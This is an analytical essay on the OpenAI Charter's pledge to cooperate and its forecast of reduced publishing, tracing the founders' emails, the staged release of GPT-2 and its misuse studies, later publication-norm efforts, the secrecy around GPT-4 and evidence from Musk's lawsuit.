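# The OpenAI Charter's pledge to cooperate and its forecast of less publishing

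## What the Charter says about cooperation and publishing, and where it came from

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for ChatGPT. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It was still a nonprofit in early 2018. OpenAI later said that Musk left its board that February. According to Timelines Wiki, the company published the Charter, a short statement of principles, on April 9, 2018. The Charter was still on its website in mid-2026, though the company had also issued a newer set of principles by then.

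OpenAI's Charter begins with its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and then sets out four principles. Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to using its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit. Under "Long-term safety", it commits to the research needed to make AGI safe, and promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. Under "Technical leadership", it argues that it has to work at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. Only the fourth principle, "Cooperative orientation", which is three sentences long, deals with publishing.

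### The wording of "Cooperative orientation"

In the first sentence, OpenAI pledges to "actively cooperate" with other research and policy institutions and says it aims to create a global community to work on AGI's challenges. It names no partner or form of cooperation. A few joint papers a year would probably satisfy the pledge, so it is hard to break.

In the second sentence, OpenAI commits to providing "public goods" that help society on the way to AGI. The Charter does not define the term, which economists use for things that anyone can use without leaving less for others, such as a published algorithm. This is the only place in the passage where OpenAI commits to producing anything.

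The third sentence, which covers publishing, begins by stating that the public goods OpenAI provides "today", in April 2018, include "publishing most of our AI research". The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Publishing is given as an example of a public good, so the commitment in the previous sentence does not apply to publishing specifically. OpenAI could stop publishing papers altogether and still maintain that it was providing public goods in some other form.

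The Charter then makes a forecast and gives a reason for it: "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". OpenAI does not define "traditional publishing", "safety" or "security". "Traditional publishing" naturally means releasing papers, code and data that let others understand and repeat the work. On an ordinary reading, safety is about systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, and security is about theft and deliberate misuse.

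The Charter does not list commercial competition as a reason to publish less. Its drafters did consider money elsewhere in the document, anticipating a need "to marshal substantial resources" and promising to minimize conflicts of interest. A reader in 2018 could therefore fairly conclude that if OpenAI came to publish less, it would be because of safety concerns.

The clause ends with the other half of the forecast, that the same concerns will increase "the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". It doesn't promise that OpenAI will share more of this research. OpenAI set no amount or date, named nobody to decide what to hold back, and offered no test for deciding it. By contrast, its promise to assist a rival gives a sample trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Taken literally, the publishing clause would allow OpenAI to share less safety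 research than it did in 2018, though the sentence clearly gives readers reason to expect more sharing of this kind as other publishing falls. OpenAI makes a firmer promise under "Long-term safety", where it commits to driving the broad adoption of safety research across the field, which is difficult to do with research that nobody outside has seen.

Some readers have read more into the passage than it says. Packt Hub, a technology site, wrote that OpenAI would publish its "most recent" research, apparently misreading "most of our", and that transparency was clearly key to OpenAI's idea of safe AI. The summary in *OpenAI Charter*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, lists a commitment to publish research, subject to safety and security constraints, but OpenAI made no such commitment.

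### Papers, code, data, weights and access

Arguments about whether OpenAI is "open" often go wrong by confusing several things a developer can share separately. A developer can publish a paper explaining a method and its results, the code that trains or runs a model, or the data the model learned from. It can also release the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer. Or it can provide access, keeping the model on its own computers and letting people use it, often for a fee, in which case users receive only the output.

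The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction a year before the Charter in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which described openness as having many dimensions, each a matter of degree. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Brundage and 25 colleagues, including OpenAI staff, placed openness on a scale from a vague description of an achievement to the release of source code, trained models and tutorials. The less a developer shares, the more skill and computing power someone else needs to rebuild the result, which hinders both criminals and honest researchers.

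Brundage and colleagues had already suggested paid access as a compromise. A central provider could offer a capability to everyone while keeping the technical details private, and could limit the speed of use and forbid harmful uses. But they also noted that outside researchers would lose visibility into the technology and that power would become concentrated in the provider.

The publishing clause is about research. The Charter does not use the words "open source" or promise to release model weights. A company could keep every model private and still publish full accounts of how it built them, which would count as traditional publishing. It could also release a model's weights while disclosing almost nothing about the training, so that others could use the model but not repeat the work.

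### From "encouraged to publish" to "less open"

The Charter's caution was a retreat from the ideals OpenAI had publicly stated at its founding. OpenAI (2015) wrote in its launch announcement on December 11, 2015 that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. There were no exceptions in the announcement. Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy at the time of the launch, saying that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

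The founders had been privately planning exceptions for months. In a June 2015 email collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that there would be an ongoing conversation about what to open-source and what not to. On November 20, three weeks before the launch, Altman described a plan for bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The plan gave a named body the power to decide, which the publishing clause does not.

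Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander published a long attack on the policy, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander imagined a race between a careful developer, Dr. Good, and a careless one, Dr. Amoral. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope is that the best researchers will side with Dr. Good and make the race unfair. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, that advantage disappears, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing.

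Alexander acknowledged that the argument rests on two assumptions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to superhuman ability so fast that there is little time to react. The second is that such a system would be hard to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, openness makes more sense, because it stops any single owner from gaining too much power. He thought that benefit too small to justify the risk, and ended by hoping OpenAI's leaders had a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly.

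Weeks later, on January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk. Musk forwarded the message to colleagues, and Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. He restated the hard-takeoff argument fairly and largely accepted its conclusion, writing that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

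Sutskever's last sentence adds, in parentheses, that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI (2024) published the email in its reply to Musk's lawsuit, the main text of its post ended the quotation just before this parenthesis. The omission hid little, since Willison (2024) quoted the fuller version a day later, but the missing words matter for judging the Charter because they give early openness a competitive purpose. OpenAI needed to win researchers from richer laboratories.

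Other emails also suggest that OpenAI published partly to recruit. While drafting the founding announcement, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Bostrom made the general point that able young researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, which gives a laboratory that wants to hire them a reason other than altruism to be open. If recruitment was an important motive for OpenAI, it might well have published less once it could attract people by other means, whether or not its research had become dangerous. One parenthesis is limited evidence, and Altman's bylaw plan suggests that the worry about safety was real from the start. But the evidence does not support the idea that altruism was OpenAI's only reason to publish, or that safety would be its only reason to stop.

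The conditional view soon became public. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that OpenAI was doing so in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. OpenAI was more specific on an "About" page from before the Charter, when it had a full-time staff of 60. It wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit", but in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

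The Charter is weaker than that page because it drops both the promise not to keep secrets for private benefit and the mention of formal processes. There is no public explanation for the omissions, which may only reflect a wish for brevity. But the promise about private benefit would have been the most useful sentence for judging what came later.

### Two arguments for holding back

By April 2018 there were two distinct arguments for publishing less. The Charter's phrase "safety and security" may well reflect both, though OpenAI did not say so explicitly.

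Bostrom argued that, in the long term, giving every laboratory the same algorithms would make the race to build very advanced AI closer and leave the leader less able to pause. If making a finished system controllable takes six more months, a team with a year's lead can do the work and stay ahead, but a team with a week's lead would be overtaken by somebody less careful. A close race also makes it harder to adopt any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable. Bostrom therefore favored treating safety research differently from other research. Openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good", so long as it did not reveal too much else. Openness about code and science would do little harm in the early years, since the knowledge would spread anyway, but could be harmful near the end of the race. This is very nearly the pattern that OpenAI forecast a year later.

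Bostrom also argued that this pattern undermines one of the main attractions of openness, which is that it reassures everyone else that they will share in the benefits of AI. A policy that a laboratory can reverse when the critical time comes "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to sharing them. The Charter's publishing clause announces such a reversal in advance.

In a report published seven weeks before the Charter, Brundage and colleagues gave the near-term argument for publishing less. They worried about misuse by criminals, propagandists and repressive states. Fraudsters, for example, could use software that imitates a particular person's voice. Publishing every new capability by default gives such people better tools. In computer security, by contrast, it was already customary to tell a software's maker about a flaw first and publish after the repair. OpenAI's summary of the report,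 *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), listed three possible remedies: assessing the risks of certain research before publication, sharing some sensitive work only with a small set of trusted organizations, and finding ways to build norms about dual use (the potential of the same work for good and harm) into the scientific community.

OpenAI's summary left out the report's warning that worries about misuse should not become an excuse for more secrecy than they require, for instance where the real motive is "corporate competitiveness". Brundage and colleagues asked anyone who changed their publishing practice to state the reasons openly, so that others could evaluate them.

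There were still arguments for openness. Musk and Altman had said that many AIs in many hands would keep any one bad actor in check. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, answered Alexander's essay directly and called for overwhelming public opposition to secret, large-scale AI projects. Bostrom doubted that a multitude of AIs would be safe, because systems built from the same published code could share the same flaw. But he took seriously the argument that outside scrutiny may help most with safety, because developers can deceive themselves about their system's safety more easily than about its abilities, which give quicker feedback. The publishing clause fits poorly with this argument, because OpenAI expected to share more safety research while publishing less about the systems themselves, and outsiders have trouble checking a safety result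 on a system they cannot examine.

If, as Bostrom argues, keeping a lead over competitors is itself a safety measure, a cautious company and one protecting its profits might withhold exactly the same paper. Their other conduct would distinguish them, because the cautious company would still publish its safety methods and at some point give up part of its lead to go slower.

The Charter was ten months old when OpenAI held back a text generator called GPT-2 for reasons of this kind. The publishing clause raises three questions about that case and the later ones. Did OpenAI withhold the paper, the code, the data, the weights or access to the model? Was the reason safety or security, or something the Charter doesn't mention? Did OpenAI share safety, policy or standards research instead?

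## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, collected by following links that Reddit users had voted up. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (another name for the weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. Given two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes, GPT-2 wrote a coherent nine-paragraph news article. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) retells this example. But the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water, and OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. Even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half the samples were reasonable.

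### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It held back the weights of the large model, the dataset and the training code.

OpenAI's stated reason was its fear that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. In the Charter's terms, this is mainly a security concern. OpenAI quoted the publishing clause in the announcement and wrote that the work might represent "the early beginnings of such concerns", which it expected to grow. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. But it believed that AI researchers would eventually have to settle on publication norms for some kinds of work, and it promised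 to discuss the subject again in six months.

OpenAI gave up only part of its traditional publishing, because it still released the GPT-2 paper. GPT-2 was a direct enlargement of a design that was already public, so a skilled team could try to rebuild it from the paper, but would need its own data, training code and computing power.

### Four releases and four partners

In May 2019 OpenAI described two mechanisms for publishing the rest of GPT-2. One was staged release, in which it would put out the models from smallest to largest and study the effects after each step. It weighed factors including how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would build something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. The releases took nine months. OpenAI at first understated the sizes of the smaller models and later corrected the figures.

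| 2019 | Parameters | First announced as | Released alongside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training dataset, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | A report on the release, a template legal agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

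The dataset was the exception to this gradual opening. OpenAI released only part of it and did not explain in its November announcement why it withheld the rest.

The other mechanism was to share the larger models privately with researchers who would study their risks. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, names four partners. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists. The University of Oregon worked on bias and the University of Texas at Austin on detection.

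The partnerships put the Charter's pledge of cooperation into practice, on strict terms. A partner could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and had to report on its work every four weeks. It had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and it needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which could be refused only on safety grounds. Some of the outside evidence on GPT-2's risks therefore came from researchers whose papers OpenAI could block. There is no sign that it blocked any, and some of the partners' findings were unwelcome.

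### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran surveys on how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. In their early work, they gave the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article and had it write the rest. A person then picked the few most readable of about 20 attempts. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real *Times* articles. Picking the best attempts made the model look better than it was on average, but this was deliberate, because a propagandist would also discard bad drafts.

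In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and other stray text. About 200 people per model, recruited online, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the answers into a score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away.

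OpenAI based its decision on the last release partly on these numbers. By November the 774-million-parameter model had been public for three months, so the question was how much more harm the full model could do than that one. The previous step in size had added 0.65 to the score and this one would add 0.19, an increase that was not statistically significant. OpenAI wrote that the small increase made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model".

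The inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents, and they tested only one news story. They also found that the full model's advantage lay mostly in its best stories, with 19 readers giving it a perfect score against 14 for the smaller model. That advantage would help someone who generates many drafts and keeps the best. More generally, if each model is compared only to the last one released, a series of small steps can add up to a large one that nobody assessed as a whole.

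To test what happens when someone deliberately adapts the model, the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on extremist writing from four ideologies. The resulting models produced propaganda mostly consistent with the ideology they were trained on. Fine-tuning also made an existing detector much worse at recognizing the output as machine-written. But the detector almost never mistook human writing for machine output, so even a few positive results from one network of accounts would be grounds for suspicion.

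OpenAI's best detector recognized text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, short of the 99.9% or more that OpenAI had estimated in August a working system would need. The gap mattered because most text online at the time was written by people. Out of a million posts written by people, a detector that wrongly flags 5% would flag 50,000, and one that wrongly flags 0.1% would flag 1,000. OpenAI published the detector anyway, while acknowledging that it would also help people trying to evade detection.

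OpenAI's staff watched public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no code and no working scheme, and the people talking showed little technical understanding. OpenAI concluded in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that state-backed groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model and the hardest to observe.

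The sample outputs, detectors, surveys and template agreement are a fair amount of safety and policy research for one model. In this respect GPT-2 fits the publishing clause well, since OpenAI temporarily limited how much of the model it published while publishing more about its risks.

### The objections of 2019

Many AI researchers thought the staged release was a mistake. Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI". In August, VentureBeat reported the accusation that the release was a publicity stunt, noting that OpenAI had changed its nonprofit status in March and had recently raised $1 billion from Microsoft. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI had given selected news outlets access to a demonstration version while withholding the model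 from everyone else.

The motive is hard to establish, but the publicity did have a drawback. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention had first prompted people on the forums to discuss misuse. OpenAI did, however, list what it was withholding and why, and it gave the full model away nine months later, which a company guarding a commercial secret would have had little reason to do. Crootof, a law professor who had commented on a draft of the February announcement, worried that safety could become a pretext for secrecy, a concern also raised in the 2018 report on malicious use. She wanted developers to state their reasons openly, as the report had recommended, and also to disclose what the system can do. OpenAI largely met that standard in 2019.

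Critics also objected that withholding the model harmed science. Researchers could not check OpenAI's results without the large model, and those at poorer institutions could not afford to build their own. OpenAI partly addressed this by sharing the model with partners, but there were only four partner institutions, and each agreement took a long time to negotiate. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that private sharing should not put researchers with little computing power at too great a disadvantage, but they did not solve the problem.

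The best-supported objection was that GPT-2 was easy to replicate. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so privately. Later that month two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, publicly released a copy of the full-size model. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the two students had no previous experience with language models and that the training would cost about $50,000 at cloud-computing prices. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and built a substitute for OpenAI's dataset. People were still downloading that substitute nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

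Gokaslan and colleagues argued that if two students could do this, many others could too, so delay was pointless. They also thought that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, so releasing one would help people detect such text. They said they had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 paper's authors about technical details, without success.

OpenAI had acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce its results. It claimed only that its strategy would limit how many organizations did so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences. The record mostly supports that claim. No public copy of the full-size model appeared for about six months. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also replicated the model, planned to publish it but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and the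 makers of Grover all limited their own releases, at least for a while. But by November OpenAI accepted that obscurity would no longer protect anyone, because it had already described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated people could build the full-size one.

### When publication helps attackers more

Much of this argument borrowed its terms from computer security and its custom of warning a software's maker before the public. OpenAI called its own policy "responsible disclosure". Gokaslan turned the comparison against OpenAI, since delays in computer security are often only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison holds at all. (Dafoe, like Crootof, had commented on OpenAI's draft.)

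In their framework, publication helps attackers to the extent that they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders under the same two conditions, but only if a good defense exists and is practical to put in place. By this test, publishing software flaws tends to help defenders, because a programmer can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone.

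Convincing fake text exploits people's trust in fluent writing, a social weakness that no software update can fix. Warning the public may even do harm if it makes people distrust true information too. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, which might still justify publishing.

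Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also weakens the argument that withholding GPT-2 achieved little because others could easily replicate it. Publication most helps people who have the skill to use a result but not to produce it themselves. A laboratory with money and expertise gains little from downloading a model, and someone who cannot run it gains nothing. Publishing the weights especially helps people who cannot pay for training. Two computer science students were able to copy GPT-2 with free computing from Google, but this does not show that a typical spammer could. Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the argument that a result is harmless to publish because somebody else soon will. If every laboratory reasoned that way, none would hold anything back, so they thought researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow.

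The evidence for releasing the model as a defensive tool was mixed. The makers of Grover had found that their model was good at spotting its own fake news. But Solaiman and colleagues got better results from a detector built on RoBERTa, a type of model that does not generate text, than from one built on a version of GPT-2 of similar size. The detector did need samples of GPT-2's writing, which OpenAI had released in May without the large models that wrote them. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend this kind of release, which helps defenders more than attackers.

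### Whether the worry was misplaced

OpenAI has since changed its view of the episode. In a March 2025 statement on safety, it described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump. It contrasted this with iterative deployment, its later policy of releasing systems, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards as it learns.

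Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly. As Nolan reported, he said that the decision had not depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that releasing the model in steps and sharing lessons at each one was already iterative deployment. He worried more about the burden of proof, because he thought the company was treating concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, similarly warned against concluding that OpenAI had been silly without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake.

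A year later, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) came closer to Brundage's account of the history but not to his view of the risk. Altman wrote that the fear about releasing GPT-2's weights was "in retrospect" a "misplaced worry", but that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. He called this strategy one of the most important things the company had figured out, and described it as giving society time to understand and absorb each new level of AI ability.

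Altman may well be right that GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage. But the absence of observed misuse in 2019 is poor evidence on whether the delay helped. The full model was not publicly available for most of that period, so nine months without observed misuse would be expected whether the model was harmless or the delay was working. There is also no comparison case in which OpenAI released everything in February. The monitoring covered mainly public forums and missed the groups that OpenAI considered most capable.

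Misuse after November 2019 would be better evidence about how dangerous the model was, but it would not settle what the delay achieved, because by then researchers had detectors and survey results that did not exist in February. The delay is better judged by whether anyone used the time. Researchers did, though detection never reached the level OpenAI wanted, and there is little evidence that the public became more skeptical of what it read.

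A decision can also be reasonable even if the worry behind it turns out to be wrong. As Crootof pointed out, a developer can release a model later but cannot take it back. OpenAI did not know in February what the surveys would show, and a nine-month wait for other researchers to get the largest model seems acceptable for finding out. That reasoning is much less persuasive for a delay with no end date or no studies planned.

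OpenAI did not release the weights of its later language models for years, though one might have expected it to if the worry was misplaced. In April 2025 its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, described a planned open model as "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Iterative deployment, as OpenAI came to practice it, mostly meant giving people access to models that stayed on its own computers.

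### What became of the publication norms

OpenAI had hoped that GPT-2 would start a wider effort to agree on publication norms. That effort moved to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. In March 2019 the Partnership held a dinner with OpenAI at which guests played the review board of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish a risky result. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, reports a survey of 20 researchers conducted afterwards. Some still favored openness in almost all cases, others wanted review before publication, and the rest preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that any restrictions should be standard across the field rather than invented by each organization.

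OpenAI began working with the Partnership on AI on a formal project that June. *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* lists alternatives to immediate publication, including staged release, announcing a fixed date in advance, and waiting for a particular event, such as another group being about to publish. On the project page, the Partnership also warns of companies that protect intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

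The main result was a white paper, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It has six recommendations, including that researchers discuss the possible consequences of their work in their papers, that laboratories review risks earlier, and that conferences review dangerous submissions separately. The recommendations are sensible, and all are voluntary. The Partnership acknowledged that researchers still had no consensus on the subject. It also acknowledged that outsiders have difficulty telling a laboratory with a real safety concern from one protecting valuable technology, but it offered no test for doing so.

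After that, the Partnership on AI turned its attention from how research is published to how products are deployed. In April 2023 it began consulting experts, including some from OpenAI, on its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), which came out that October. The blogger Boucher asked its online tool about openly releasing a cutting-edge model and was advised to begin with staged rollouts and restricted access. So something like the GPT-2 procedure survived as advice about releasing models. There was never agreement on the original question of which research findings a laboratory should publish and who should decide.

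## GPT-4 and the charge of commercial secrecy

OpenAI had no agreed norms to follow when it decided how much to publish about GPT-4, the language model it released on March 14, 2023. Since GPT-2, it had set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, and ChatGPT had made it famous in late 2022. Two months before the release, Microsoft had agreed to invest a further $10 billion.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long but covers how the company built the model in only a few sentences. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data, then trained it further using people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI withheld the rest of the architecture, the model's size, the hardware and computing power, the construction of the dataset and the training method.

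OpenAI gave two reasons for the omissions in the GPT-4 report, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The Charter's publishing clause mentions safety but not competition. OpenAI did not explain which reason applied to which omission, but it evidently regarded the two as separate, because in the report's next paragraph it wrote of weighing "competitive and safety considerations" against the scientific value of transparency.

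OpenAI shared some safety and policy work instead. It published a system card describing risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and it released Evals, its software for testing models. It also explained how it had forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. The forecast used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power used in training and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The constant c is the loss that no amount of computing power can remove. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. A similar method predicted its performance on most of a set of programming problems.

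OpenAI reasonably argued that forecasting a model's abilities before training it is important for safety. But its charts set GPT-4's computing power to 1, and it gave no values for the constants in its formula. Outsiders could see that the method had worked for OpenAI but could not check the calculation.

### Sutskever's two explanations

The day after the release, The Verge published James Vincent's interview with Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, as *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* (2023). Sutskever called both competition and safety "self evident" reasons for secrecy, but said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He said GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, and many other companies wanted to do the same thing. He expected safety to become a more salient reason once people could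 easily use such models to cause great harm.

Sutskever gave much the same account in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a recording dated April 26. The interviewer asked whether OpenAI had closed its models because of the danger or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever answered that the models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the main reason. "Right now, it is indeed in the competitive phase", he said, but one day safety would be the obvious reason. He gave the example of a system that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including renting the space and hiring the technicians, which he considered too powerful to open-source.

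These two statements are the best evidence that OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 went beyond what the publishing clause had forecast. Sutskever was well placed to know the reasons, and he had an incentive to name safety first, since it was the more flattering reason and the one people expected from the Charter. Most other evidence about OpenAI's motives comes from critics, competitors, or the timing of its deals.

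Sutskever did not rule out safety as a reason, and one executive's interviews do not establish what everyone at the company thought. The Charter's clause about publishing less is only a forecast, so OpenAI did not break it. The secrecy is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier promise not to keep information private for private benefit, a promise the Charter left out.

OpenAI could reply, following Bostrom, that staying ahead of less careful competitors is itself a safety measure. But Sutskever did not make that argument in either interview. He described competition as a reason separate from safety and as a sign of "a maturation of the field".

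When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AGI made no sense if it was going to be extremely powerful. His admission of error is an odd description of the history, because his own 2016 email had treated openness as a temporary policy. He also answered a slightly different question. The danger of letting anyone run a very powerful system is a good reason to withhold its weights, but publishing its parameter count wouldn't let anyone run it. Knowing the size and training method would help a well-funded company build its own model, which is a safety problem only if that company is careless or malicious.

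### The critics of 2023

Ben Schmidt, an executive at the software company Nomic AI, objected most to the secrecy about training data. He told Vincent that people need to know what assumptions a model has absorbed to judge where it will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow.

Without the training data, OpenAI's test results are also harder to check. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam questions during training, so it scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result. It also found that the training data included parts of BIG-bench, a public set of tests, and left BIG-bench out of its reported results. These precautions were sensible, but outsiders had to take them on trust because they could not search the data themselves.

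Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. Some observers suspected that OpenAI also feared copyright lawsuits. Sutskever did not respond when Vincent asked whether the company could rule out pirated material in the data. His silence proves little, but legal risk would be another motive that appears in neither the Charter nor the GPT-4 report.

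William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right as a company to keep its methods private, but he thought doing so set a "bad precedent". When the model gave people false information, he asked, how could outside researchers suggest a better method without knowing the existing one? Sutskever conceded that there was merit in having more people study the models, and said that OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access for this purpose. Access helps researchers find failures but is much less useful for tracing them to their cause in the data or training, so Falcon's objection still has force.

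Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but saw valid concerns about the centralization of power. "It shouldn't be up to individual companies" to decide, she said. She wanted written standards and a larger role for independent bodies in judging whether a model was safe to release. Her objection applies whatever OpenAI's motive was, because even a company that sincerely fears misuse benefits commercially from secrecy.

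OpenAI had gone a little way toward meeting it. In the GPT-4 report, the company committed to independent auditing and said it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on how much to disclose. But OpenAI would choose the advisers and could ignore their advice. It named no recipients and set no date, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it carried out the plan. In a later complaint against OpenAI, which HackerNoon reposted, Musk alleged that only OpenAI and Microsoft knew GPT-4's internal details. He alleged this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for a claim the party believes but does not know first-hand, so it does not settle the matter.

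In a February 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*, well before GPT-4, the journalist Karen Hao reported that competition and the need for money were eroding OpenAI's founding ideals of transparency and collaboration. In OpenAI's defense, it published a detailed paper on GPT-3, its next large language model, three months later, and the secrecy Hao described was more about how the company operated than about what it put in its papers. But given her reporting, it is difficult to argue that commercial pressure on OpenAI's openness began with GPT-4.

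### What Musk's lawsuit did and did not decide

In his first lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk alleged that the founders had agreed to create an open-source nonprofit, and that "commercial considerations" were behind the secrecy about GPT-4, according to Axios' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over breach of contract* (2024). In the later complaint, he argued that OpenAI and Microsoft stood to make a fortune selling technology that the nonprofit would otherwise have given away.

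Musk is a poor witness on this point because he had founded a competing company, xAI, before he sued. OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to hurt a competitor. The documents from the lawsuit are more useful. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers summarized many of them in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

In March 2018, the month before OpenAI published the Charter, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture selling hardware and services for training AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather researchers so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The plans did not deal with publishing, as far as the order shows, but OpenAI's leadership was already thinking about commercial ventures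 when the Charter came out.

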